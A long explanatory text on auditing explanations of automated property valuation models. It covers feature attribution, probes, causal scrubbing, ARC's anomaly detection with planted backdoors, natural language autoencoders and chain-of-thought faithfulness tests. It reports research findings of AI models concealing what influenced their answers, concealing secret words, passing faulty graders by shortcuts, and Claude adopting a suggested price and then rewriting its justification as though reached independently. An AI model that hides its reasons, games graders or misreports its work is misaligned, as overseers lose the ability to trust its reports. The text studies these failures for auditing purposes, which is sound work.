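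The researchers used the coefficients to design test apartments that the model would get wrong, since they could see that it would add $350,000 for every extra bathroom. Transparency helped the researchers, who were looking for a flaw, but not the people trying to value twelve apartments.

### Placebo explanations

People who make better decisions with an explanation than without one may just be looking more carefully, or relying on something else on the screen, rather than using the explanation's content. Medical trials deal with this problem by giving some patients a placebo. Similarly, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) gave some participants placebo explanations in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*.

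Researchers recruited 796 people online and showed them pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices. One model in each pair was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. Both were tested on New York listings, where the Los Angeles model did worse. People saw a bar chart of each model's most important features and chose the model they thought would be more accurate. The charts showed either SHAP credits, weights from one of two kinds of linear regression (ridge and lasso), or random numbers. The researchers used both a basic set of 19 features and a larger set of 27 that included categorical features.

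| Explanation | Correct, 19 features | Correct, 27 features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

SHAP's 61.6% is about 7 points higher than the result for the placebo, which used random numbers, and most of that gain comes from the larger set of features. Comparing SHAP with guessing instead would overstate the gain, at nearly 12 points. The regression weights did no better than random numbers overall.

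People who saw random numbers still chose correctly 60% of the time with the larger set. Dinu and colleagues suspect that they picked whichever model had the smaller error on each listing, despite instructions not to. Choosing this way gives the right answer for six of the ten listings in the larger set and five of the ten in the basic one, which fits the results well. The researchers present this as a guess that needs to be tested in a separate experiment.

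They also point out that they measured only whether novices could pick the more accurate model. Checking whether a logo influenced a valuation is a different and perhaps easier task. But a reviewer who says an explanation was helpful might have said the same if the explanation had been random numbers.

### Checking an explanation before relying on it

These experiments suggest a short procedure for a lender or tax authority that plans to use explanations in its reviews. It adapts Zhou and colleagues' advice to do a "dry run" on models that are certain to use a known feature.

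1. Write down the question the explanation has to answer, such as whether removing the logo would lower the estimate for large houses. If running the model a few hundred times would answer it, do that first.
2. Plant a marker. Choose half of the past sales at random, add 50 to their prices, and record the choice in a new column. Train a copy of the model and confirm that switching the marker moves its estimates by about 50. If half the background houses have the marker, the marginal version of SHAP should then give it about 25 on a marked house and about −25 on an unmarked one.
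3. Test for false alarms. Assign the marker at random again, but leave the prices alone. Switching it should now have almost no effect, and neither should it get much credit. For a model that reads photographs, run both tests with a faint mark as well as an obvious one.
4. Let someone other than the model's owner choose the method, the background sample and the houses, and run the explanations on the system that customers use.
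5. Change the inputs that the explanation names, along with a few suspicious ones that it doesn't name, and see whether the estimates move as expected. Keep the altered houses realistic.
6. Test the reviewers too. Ask for their own estimate before they see the model's, warn them about unusual houses, and include some random explanations and some models with a planted fault. Their approval is worth little if they approve those just as often.

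## Looking inside the network for how the price was produced

An auditor can delete a column or paint over a logo, but some features have no column or fixed place in a picture. Suppose an agency accepts only large houses and describes them in a gushing tone. A network that reads the descriptions could use the tone to price houses. The auditor can't remove the tone without rewriting the text, which changes words that buyers might care about.

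Changing inputs across many houses also provides little evidence about how the model priced one new house. A model may price thousands of houses by their size and the next one by a logo, and that price may still be right. To find out how the network produced a price, researchers examine its activations, the numbers its units pass from layer to layer.

### Finding a direction for the watermark

Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for a direction, which is a pattern across many units. The simplest way to find one is to record one layer's activations for photographs with a watermark and for similar photographs without one, average each group, and subtract one average from the other.

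Suppose a layer has three units, and their average activations are (4, 1, 7) for photographs with a watermark and (2, 1, 3) for those without. The direction is the difference, (2, 0, 4). A photograph's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in the direction. The two averages score 36 and 16. A new photograph with activations (3, 5, 6) scores 30, which is closer to the watermark average. A linear probe is a similar method that uses a small regression to predict the watermark from the activations.

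A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the watermark, but not that the price depends on it. Suppose one unit holds the floor area, another holds the watermark, and the output is 100 plus twice the first unit. A probe will detect the watermark perfectly, but this is the Size model, whose output doesn't depend on the watermark. The probe would succeed even without a watermark unit, because every large house in the past sales has a watermark, so the probe can infer it from the area unit.

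### Changing the activations

Researchers test whether the network uses the information by changing the activations and watching the output. Šekrst and Geld take their standard example from an experiment on the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. The experimenters asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and an internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, the swap should not have changed the answer in this way.

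The features came from a second, more readable network that imitates the original, so they may not match the original's parts. But the researchers measured the effect on the original network, which makes the result more convincing.

Interventions can still mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that a change along a direction can alter the output as expected by activating a "dormant parallel pathway". Here is a toy version. A network has three units. The first holds the floor area, the second is 1 if there is a watermark and 0 otherwise, and the third is 0 for every real house. The price is:

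100 + 2 × first unit + 200 × third unit

This network prices every real house by its area. The direction that gives equal weight to the second and third units perfectly separates houses with a watermark from those without, because of the second unit. To move a large house with a watermark to the "no watermark" position along this direction, the auditor lowers both units by ½, from 1 and 0 to ½ and −½. The third unit then lowers the price from 500 to 400. The auditor would conclude that the watermark was worth 100, although removing it from the photograph does not change the price. It is therefore worth editing the photograph too, where possible.

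### Causal scrubbing

These interventions test one part of a network at a time. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test a complete hypothesis about how a network produces its output. (Redwood is an AI safety research organisation.) The method works as follows:

1. Write the hypothesis as a diagram that states what each important part of the network computes. Every other part counts as unimportant.
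2. Pick a house. For each important part, replace its activation with the one from a random house that has the same value for whatever that part supposedly computes.
3. For the unimportant parts, use the activations from any random house.
4. Make all the replacements together, working back from the output to the inputs, and measure how much accuracy is left.

Suppose one part of a photograph network responds to size and another to the watermark, and the hypothesis is that only the size part matters. Scrubbing then replaces the watermark part's activations with those from random houses, which has the same effect as shuffling the watermark column. The mean error stays at zero for Size and rises to 50 for Mixed and 100 for Watermark. Shuffling the prices among the houses would also give a mean error of 100, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance for Size, 50% for Mixed and none for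 Watermark.

The method replaces a part's activations with ones recorded when the network prices other houses, rather than with zeros, because the part may never take the value zero. In that case, setting it to zero could change the price by putting the network in an unusual state rather than by removing information.

Redwood Research tried the method on two small networks. One checked whether sequences of brackets were balanced. A hypothesis about its main parts recovered 84 to 88% of its performance in less detailed versions and 72% in the most detailed one. The other was a language model that continued repeated patterns. A simple account of how it did this recovered 35% of its performance, and a version with several extra routes for information recovered 86%.

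A high score doesn't guarantee that the hypothesis is right. Suppose an auditor mistakes the watermark part of the Watermark model for a size detector. Scrubbing then exchanges that part's activations only among houses of the same size, which all have the same watermark in the toy market. The price never changes, so the false hypothesis scores 100%. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't distinguish between two features that are perfectly correlated in the data.

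The method also needs a starting hypothesis. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a general theory of simplified but faithful accounts of a network. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes tests in this tradition and warns that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the network's actual causal structure.

Buck Shlegeris, who co-developed causal scrubbing, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led his team to give up interpretability research a few months later. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. Another researcher replied that explanations of small networks doing modular arithmetic had held up well under the same test, though those networks are also toys. Shlegeris would rather judge interpretability tools by whether they help with a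 practical task. For an appraisal model, a suitable task would be to find a watermark that someone has planted.

### Flagging a price with an unusual cause

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has proposed a way to detect when a model produces a single output in an unusual way. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* begins with the example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means extracting information that a model holds internally. The model may predict the same picture of the diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will tamper with the cameras.

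ARC plans to collect cases in which the diamond looked safe and was safe, and to use the network's internal workings to explain why it predicted a diamond in them. A program then checks whether the same explanation applies to each new prediction. In the trusted cases, the picture stays the same because the cameras keep recording an undisturbed diamond. If a thief swaps in a perfect copy between two frames of video, the picture stays the same only because someone made the copy to match. The normal explanation no longer applies, so the program flags the prediction.

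This is different from looking for unusual inputs, because whether a case is unusual doesn't determine whether the model handles it in an unusual way.

The Either model, for which a large area or a watermark is enough for a price of 500, shows how this could work for a valuation. Suppose the trusted cases are houses without watermarks whose floor area a surveyor has confirmed. The normal explanation for a price of 500 is then that part of the network responds to the large area. Another house has a watermark and a recorded area of 100 square metres, but an extension has since doubled its size. Either returns 500, which is correct, so the eventual sale price will not reveal a problem. The normal explanation accounts for only 300, however, so the check flags the valuation. The flag is useful because the next house with a watermark and a small recorded area may really be small, and Either would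 still return 500.

Real prices have many causes, and a few bad causes may be present in the trusted cases. ARC therefore suggests choosing a small number ε larger than the share of the effect that bad causes could explain. Any set of causes that explains at least 1 − ε of the effect in the trusted cases counts as "plausibly good". The check flags a new case if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it.

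Suppose floor area explains 90% of the high prices in the trusted cases, a luxury finish explains 8% and the logo 2%. The auditor doesn't know which causes are bad.

- If ε is 1%, only all three causes together explain enough, so the check misses a price that comes from the logo.
- If ε is 3%, area and finish are enough without the logo, so the check flags the logo and nothing else.
- If ε is 10%, area is enough by itself, so the check also flags houses with a luxury finish.

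ARC considers false alarms like the last one manageable, but worries more about legitimate causes that were absent from the trusted cases. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in those cases, and the model later finds a clever way to stop a thief, the check may flag the defence as if it were tampering. An AVM that correctly adds value for a garden studio could set off the same alarm if no house in the trusted cases had one.

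A second sensor might help, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defence works, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is still there, but a thief has to fake each reading separately. We could check whether the two readings agree because of the same common cause as in the trusted cases. ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it knew more about how the explanations would work. The idea might not help much against a logo, which could raise both the predicted price and the predicted rent.

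ARC suggests testing such methods on networks with a backdoor, a planted signal that makes the network return a large number. The method must recognise the inputs that contain the signal. In the hardest version, the defender must commit to a method before the attacker decides how to plant the backdoor.

### Can anyone find these explanations?

ARC had spent much of 2022 trying to define "explanation" and still had no adequate definition when it published the proposal. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identifies another problem, finding the explanations, as the one most likely to be the main technical risk.

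ARC is optimistic because the explanation has to be usable by a program rather than a person, so it can be enormous. If the explanation were no larger than the model, a computer might search for both at once during training. ARC admits that explanations can be larger. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, the rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining one regularity may require a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC argues that such a pattern matters only if it turns up often enough while the model runs, so a search that takes about as much computation as running the model should find it too. ARC called this plausible but had no strong argument that it holds in the worst case.

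Shlegeris's pessimism doesn't directly refute this, because a colleague took him to be talking about explanations that people can fully understand, and ARC doesn't need those. But the Redwood results are still discouraging, because if the best account of a tiny bracket-checking network leaves more than a tenth of its performance unexplained, a similar account of an AVM would probably flag many normal valuations.

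### Translating activations into English

A newer method requires no hypothesis in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two adapted copies of the language model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives a single activation (here, the whole list of numbers at one layer and one word) and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for a close match, which the researchers measure as:

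1 − (squared error of the rebuilt activation ÷ squared error of always guessing the average activation)

A perfect match scores 1, and the researchers' systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. A system could score well without producing readable English, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model and penalised the verbalizer for drifting from the summaries' style.

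The method suits language models rather than ordinary price networks, because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study. It could help with a language model that values houses from their descriptions. The verbalizer's output might mention the gushing tone of a description before anyone suspected that tone affected the price.

This method has already helped trace a spurious cue. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or other languages. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then found faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

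In another case, the researchers told the model to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method for tracing causes inside the network supported this. A user who saw only the correct answer would naturally have credited the tool.

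But the descriptions also contain a substantial number of false claims about the text, and the rate of false claims did not fall during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more often true. The method is also limited by the computation it requires, since each activation takes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to describe.

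### Identifying a state without explaining it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld published an objection to this scoring, which they illustrate with an imaginary description of a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to rebuild the activation, so the second half could be false without lowering the score. Similarly, "the listing has a gushing tone, and the model is using it to judge the garden" could score well even if the model was using the tone to guess the floor area.

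Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tested something close to this by deleting single claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which seems to favour the method. But among the false claims, deleting those related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld conclude that claims raise the score by being close to the right topic, and that true claims raise it more only because they tend to be closest. Every claim tested was about the text, so the results provide no evidence about claims that describe what the model was doing.

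The developers' best answer is their intervention experiments. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time. In another test, changing "reward" to "penalty" made the model more likely to give the odd number the user had asked for. Šekrst and Geld accept that these states influence the output, but say the experiments don't show that a state is the "belief" named in the description.

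Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves say that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithfulness, and they advise users to treat the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, is less cautious in its announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), where the subtitle describes turning "Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld add that other ways to check are often unavailable where people most want the tool, such as when a model may be hiding a goal. This is less of a problem for house prices, because an auditor can usually rewrite a listing and see whether the predicted price changes.

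They propose three conditions for using the descriptions as evidence. Users should test a sample of the explanatory claims by intervention, report those claims separately from claims that only identify the state, and require stronger evidence where a mistake would do more harm. They also want the error rate on checkable claims published as a minimum estimate of the error rate on the rest.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better. Chalnev took the 95.7% mostly as a sign that the reconstruction worked, not that the descriptions were good.

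Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, report a more favourable result. They studied models that had been trained to conceal a secret word, and in most cases they recovered the word by describing how each model's activations differed from those of the original model. The descriptions can therefore reveal hidden information, though naming a word is still identification in Šekrst and Geld's sense.

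*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. This is stricter than scoring the description as a whole, but it deliberately does not test whether the claim describes what the model goes on to compute.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, come closer to the question an appraiser would ask. One of their tests checks whether the descriptions reveal that a hint misled the model, which concerns what caused the answer as well as what information was present. They improved the results by using activations from several layers and positions, and also reduced the number of false claims. They found that every score improved early in training, but that long training could make some of them worse. Mossing helped develop the original method, so independent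 confirmation would be useful.

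## Checking the reasons a language model gives for its own valuation

An auditor can also ask a language model why it valued a house as it did. This requires no special tools and the answer is in plain English, but it may be plausible without being faithful to how the price was produced. How to check the answer depends on whether the language model produced the price itself or only put another model's valuation into words.

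### When another model set the price

*EXPRESS* (Du, Wang and Peng, 2025) describes an open-source valuation system, built on data from Taiwan, that uses a language model to explain prices. The user enters what they know about a property and sets conditions for choosing similar ones, such as a range of ages. The system finds the closest matches and uses them to fill gaps in the property's record. It passes the completed record to LightGBM, a program that predicts the price by combining many decision trees. A language model then receives the property, its predicted price and the similar properties, and writes an explanation that compares the properties feature by feature.

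Du and colleagues present these explanations as a remedy for black-box valuations and as a way to comply with the law. But they report no evaluation of the system, either of how accurate its prices are or of whether its explanations name the features that LightGBM used.

The language model would probably do badly on a test of faithfulness, because it receives no information about how LightGBM reached its price. Suppose the Size model or the Watermark model replaced LightGBM. Both price the large house with a watermark at 500, so the language model would receive the same input in either case and have no basis for writing different explanations. It would presumably cite the floor area both times, which would be correct only for Size. Babic and Cohen's court clerk was in the same position, having to explain a judge's decision by looking through other cases.

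If the user doesn't know how old the building is, the system enters the average age of neighbouring buildings. The explanation could then cite the building's typical age as a reason for the price, although nobody knows its actual age.

A developer could improve such a system by giving the language model an attribution for the prediction, such as the marginal Shapley values. An auditor could then check each sentence against those values, though any faults in the attribution would carry over into the text.

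### When the language model sets the price

*On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (Geerts, Reusens and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on property records from King County, Flanders, Barcelona and Beijing. Each model had to give a price, then a range with a 90% chance of containing the true price, and then the five features that had influenced its estimate most. The prompt that worked best overall included ten other properties with their prices, half nearby and half with similar features. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini had a mean error of 18.6% in King County, compared with 13.8% for LightGBM. Its 90% ranges there contained the true price only 35.5% of the time. These models are now old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones.

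GPT-4o-mini's top five features overlapped with the ones that SHAP ranked highest for LightGBM, mainly on characteristics of the property itself. This agreement doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini's explanations are correct, because SHAP values for LightGBM describe only LightGBM. If a language model gets its prices in a different way, an explanation that repeats LightGBM's reasons would be unfaithful. The paper's abstract says that the agreement confirms the language models' trustworthiness, but its methods section says that the comparison doesn't test whether the explanations are correct, and that checking their faithfulness would take expert assessments or adversarial testing.

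The disagreements are just as hard to interpret. LightGBM relied heavily on location, but GPT-4o-mini listed it among its top five features only in Barcelona. Geerts and colleagues think the language models struggled to use addresses and coordinates. If so, leaving them off the list was faithful. But adding the prices of nearby properties to the prompt typically helped more than adding the prices of similar ones, so location affected the estimates through the examples. The ten example prices may have mattered more than any feature of the house, but a list of the house's features would not include them.

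GPT-4o-mini also produced the list after the price, so the list can't have influenced the price. Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, can influence the answer, and most research on faithfulness is about chain of thought.

### The hint test

To check a chain of thought, researchers ask the model the same question with and without a cue that shouldn't matter. If the answer changes to match the cue, the cue influenced it. They then read the reasoning the model wrote with the cue present. If that reasoning never mentions the cue, it has left out something that influenced the answer.

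Miles Turpin and three colleagues introduced this test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they gave the models worked examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models then tended to answer (A) to new questions, and their explanations for those answers didn't mention the pattern.

In 2025, Anthropic ran the test with six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. It reported average disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1, though the rate for a particular hint was often below 20%. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, summarises the result as disclosure in well under 20% of cases, which is too low as an average. Further training that rewarded correct answers increased disclosure at first, but the rate soon levelled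 off. Anthropic concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal unwanted behaviour but can't rule it out.

Newer models have replaced both of these, and disclosure varies so much between models and hints that a lender should test the model it uses. The lender should also score the chain of thought and the final answer separately, because the two can diverge and a homeowner will often see only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies this divergence in models that anyone can download.

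### A hint test for house valuations

An auditor could make several copies of one property file that differ in a single line. Here are some invented results, in thousands of dollars, averaged over repeated runs:

| Line added to the file | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 500 |
| Asking price: 450 | 480 |
| Asking price: 550 | 530 |
| File reference: 450 | 498 |
| File reference: 550 | 502 |

Raising the asking price by 100 raises the estimate by 50. Researchers call the ratio of these changes, 50 ÷ 100 or 0.5, an anchoring index. For the file reference, the index is 4 ÷ 100, or 0.04.

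An asking price can be evidence of value, so an index of 0.5 for it isn't necessarily a fault. Whether the model may use it depends on the purpose of the valuation. Any consistent response to a file reference is a mistake, because a file reference is not evidence of value. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes a benchmark, AnchorBench, that separates plausible from irrelevant anchors in much the same way.

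Comparing the estimates shows whether an input influenced them. To measure how often the model discloses that influence, the auditor also has to check each house's explanation against the change in its estimate. Suppose the auditor adds a high asking price to the files of 200 houses, the estimate rises for 120 of them, and 30 of those 120 explanations include the asking price as a reason. The disclosure rate is 30 out of 120, or 25%. Dividing by all 200 would give 15%, which is too low because it includes 80 houses where the asking price made no difference and there was no influence to disclose. The auditor should still read those 80 explanations, because some may include the asking price as a reason even though it had no effect.

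The auditor also needs a rule for what counts as disclosure. "The house is listed at 550" only repeats the file, whereas "I raised the estimate because the seller may know about improvements that aren't in the file" gives the asking price as a reason. If another language model sorts the explanations, a person should check a sample of its decisions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) did this by comparing its automatic judge with human annotators.

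A language model may give different estimates for the same file, so the auditor should run the unaltered file several times and count only changes larger than this ordinary variation. Such rules are best set before seeing any results. To show how much freedom researchers have, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) combined nine models with different system prompts, anchor sizes, ways of presenting the anchor, questions and outlier rules, producing 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment. A researcher who saw all the results first could report whichever version was most convenient.

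### How suggested prices move a model's price

Published tests of anchoring in language models have used negotiations, general estimation questions and business decisions. The test closest to an appraisal is probably Cohen and Hage-Youssef's *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), which collected more than 350,000 recommendations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini for a product's selling price. The prompts varied a suggested price, its source (an intern, a manager or a consulting firm), and whether it appeared before or after the model's first recommendation.

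Both models moved towards the suggested price, but less so as it became economically implausible. Timing made the largest difference. After Claude had recommended a price, a single challenge repeating the suggestion and its source often led it to adopt the suggested price almost exactly. Claude also rewrote its justification as if it had worked out the new price independently. GPT-5.4 Mini changed its recommendations more cautiously.

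The product cost $12 to make. In conversations that earlier challenges had left unresolved, Claude rejected a suggested price of $10 in 87% of cases, but rejected $160 in only 19%. It almost always accepted less extreme prices, whether they were high or low. Making the product brief vaguer, or removing the costs and target margins, had little effect on the results.

A recommended selling price is partly a choice of strategy, so a model that follows a suggestion is less clearly wrong than it would be in a valuation. Still, the rewritten justifications should concern lenders, because a loan officer who sees only the final answer can't tell that someone's prompting raised the figure to 550. The lender should keep the whole conversation and get a second estimate from a new conversation that doesn't mention the asking price.

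Negotiation experiments are less relevant here because any agreement has to take account of both sides' figures, whereas an appraiser can ignore the opening price. In an example from *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), the seller of an apartment opens at $2,850 and the buyer offers $1,530.

Telling a model to ignore the suggested price may not help. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that this instruction did not effectively reduce anchoring in GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and neither did asking them to reason step by step or to reflect on their answers. The paper recommends collecting hints from several angles so that no single figure dominates. For a house, that could mean supplying recent sale prices as well as the asking price.

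The evidence conflicts on whether stronger models anchor less. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* cites one study of 11 models in which larger models and reasoning models anchored less, and another in which anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models. Accuracy isn't a dependable sign that a model resists anchors either. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models resisted anchors when they were confidently wrong, but followed them when they were unsure, even if their answers were accurate. If house valuations work the same way, the asking price will most influence valuations of unusual houses, where a lender most needs an independent figure.

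Attribution may not reveal the influence of an anchor such as the asking price. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, attributed the outputs of six models to parts of the prompt using Banzhaf values, which resemble Shapley values but give equal weight to every combination of the other inputs. The anchors mostly shifted the outputs as expected, but the part of the prompt containing the anchor didn't necessarily contribute more when they did. A more direct test is to change the asking price and record the new estimate.

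### Whether an unmentioned cue makes the reasons idle

Suppose an asking price of 550 leads a model to compare the house with larger neighbours, and it estimates 530 from those comparisons. Its explanation lists the comparisons but not the asking price. The hint test counts this as a failure, even though the comparisons did produce the estimate.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to the hint test, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In some of its examples, adding a hint changes the reasoning even though the text never mentions the hint. The paper also reports how many of the chains of thought that the hint test classed as unfaithful counted as faithful by other measures. One of these measures replaces the reasoning with filler text to see whether the answer depends on it.

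An auditor can test whether the comparisons affected the estimate by moving the reasoning to another file. The auditor takes the reasoning that the model wrote when the file gave an asking price of 550, cuts it off before it states a figure, adds it to the plain file, and has the model finish with a price. If the estimate is again 530, the asking price influenced it through the reasoning. If the estimate returns to 500, the asking price acted by some other route, and the stated reasons don't explain the extra 30. A result in between would suggest that both routes contributed.

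Other experiments suggest that both can happen. Šekrst describes one in which researchers inserted mistakes into a chain of thought, or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. Models varied widely in how much their answers depended on the reasoning, and larger, more capable models seemed to depend on it less. Researchers have also removed the information in individual reasoning steps from a model's parameters, and found that some steps affected the answer while others did not.

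The objection therefore limits what an auditor can conclude when an explanation omits a cue, but the explanation is still inadequate for a lender who wants to check the asking price. If the model chose its comparisons because they fitted 550, they are not independent evidence that the house is worth that much. So the explanation needed to mention the asking price, even if every comparison in it affected the estimate.

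### Committing to an answer too early

If a model's answer comes from a cue and the reasoning only justifies it, the model should favour that answer before it has written much reasoning. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to detect shortcuts. The paper defines shortcut reasoning as a chain of thought whose answer passes the check when a hint or a flaw in the grading is present, but fails once that hint or flaw is removed.

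They created such cases in three ways, using maths problems and questions about computer code:

- **Open hint.** The prompt said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was such and such, and gave the correct answer.
- **Hidden hint.** The correct answer appeared as the number of the maths question, or without comment at the start of the code question. Training rewarded correct answers, so the model learned to use it.
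- **Faulty grader.** The training questions were normal, but the automatic grader also accepted any maths answer divisible by 5, or any code answer containing a "2".

After each step of reasoning, Zhang and colleagues forced the model to start its final answer and recorded the probabilities of the possible next tokens. They measured its confidence as

Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. With two equally likely tokens, this is −0.69. If one has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, it rises to −0.33, and complete certainty gives 0. They plotted confidence over the course of the reasoning and used the area under the curve as the score, so a model that is confident from the beginning scores high.

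These are the AUCs for telling shortcut reasoning from faithful reasoning in three small models:

| Source of the shortcut | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Open hint | 0.78–0.83 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Hidden hint | 0.86–0.94 | 0.69–0.77 |
| Faulty grader | 0.90–0.95 | 0.70–0.77 |

Reading the reasoning worked less well than the confidence method. When GPT-4o looked for hidden-hint shortcuts in the code questions, its F1 scores were between 0.22 and 0.38, compared with 0.71 to 0.75 for the confidence method. The comparison somewhat favours the confidence method, because Zhang and colleagues chose its threshold using cases they already knew to be shortcuts, which a lender wouldn't have unless it had planted some.

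The method did worst on open hints, which are the closest match to an asking price in a property file. It also did worse on code than on maths, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the longer answers. A house price can also take several tokens, and the method looks only at the first. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

A model can also be confident early because the property is easy to value. Zhang and colleagues used only difficult maths questions, but if ten identical flats in a block have just sold, a model could reasonably settle on a price for another one before writing anything about it. Early commitment would be more suspicious for an unusual house with no close comparisons.

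Their definition also misses some shortcuts. Removing the watermark from a large house doesn't change the Either model's price, so this definition would count the valuation as faithful, even though the model would overvalue a small house with a watermark.

### Correct answers with incorrect explanations

A model's explanation can accurately describe how it reached a price and still be wrong about why houses sell for what they do. For example, a model might correctly report that it raised an estimate because a school is nearby, even though buyers in that district don't care about the school. Chacón Sartori (2026) measured this kind of mistake in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5.

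In one task, the model chose settings to make programs run faster, with only rough measurements of processor activity. In the other, it adjusted the training of a small image-recognition network and had direct information about how the training was going. In both tasks, it had to name a cause and choose a change. Chacón Sartori then checked whether the change improved the result and whether the measurements moved as the explanation implied.

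| Task | Changes that worked | Explanations that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training a network | 60% | 90% |

In one case, the model predicted that a change would speed up a program by reducing cache misses, which happen when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program became about 1% faster, but the rate of cache misses barely changed. In the training task, the model correctly identified why training had become unstable, but its fix increased the network's error on validation data by about 50%.

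The exact percentages are uncertain. Chacón Sartori estimates that the explanation scores could be off by 10 to 15 percentage points, because a measurement can change for an unrelated reason. The 72% may depend heavily on the set-up, since the average success rate on the programs never exceeded about 33% in a separate appendix experiment that varied how much history the model saw. The two tasks also differ in many ways besides how much the model could observe.

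Chacón Sartori compares the correct choices with wrong explanations to epistemic luck. He argues that understanding also requires a basing relation, meaning that one acts because of the explanation, and concludes that language models lack this. His success rates don't establish that, because an action based on a correct diagnosis can still fail. The failed remedy for unstable training was a standard response to the problem the model had identified, so the model may well have chosen it for the reason it gave.

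To test whether a model based its valuation on the reason it gives, an auditor has to change the fact cited and see whether the valuation changes. If the model's explanation attributes 20 of the estimate to a new roof, the auditor can edit the file so that the roof is old and request a new estimate. This test doesn't show whether buyers in that town really pay 20 more for a new roof, which has to be checked against sales.

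## Removing a spurious feature and deciding whether to use the model

If tests show that an AVM relies on the watermark, its developer can try to correct the model or replace it with a simpler one. A lender that buys its estimates from a provider usually can't do either, so it has to decide whether to use the model as it is. Corrections range from deleting a column to generating artificial cases with a second model. Most work only if someone has already identified the spurious feature.

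### Deleting the feature

In the toy market, deleting the watermark column and recalibrating produces the Size model without reducing accuracy. But other columns may contain the same information as the deleted one. If the table also records which office listed each house, the new model can give the office the weight that the watermark had. The developer should therefore check how well each remaining column predicts the watermark. Floor area predicts it perfectly here but should stay, so someone who knows the market has to decide which of the good predictors to remove.

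When the spurious feature is a logo in a photograph, the developer can paint over it, since there is no column to delete. But if only the agency's pictures get a patch, the model can recognize them by the patch just as well as by the logo. It is safer to cover the same corner of every photograph, both in training and in use.

Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, describe a more general way to clean the input. They write each picture as a weighted sum of patterns from a fixed list, plus a remainder that makes the sum exact:

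picture = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + remainder

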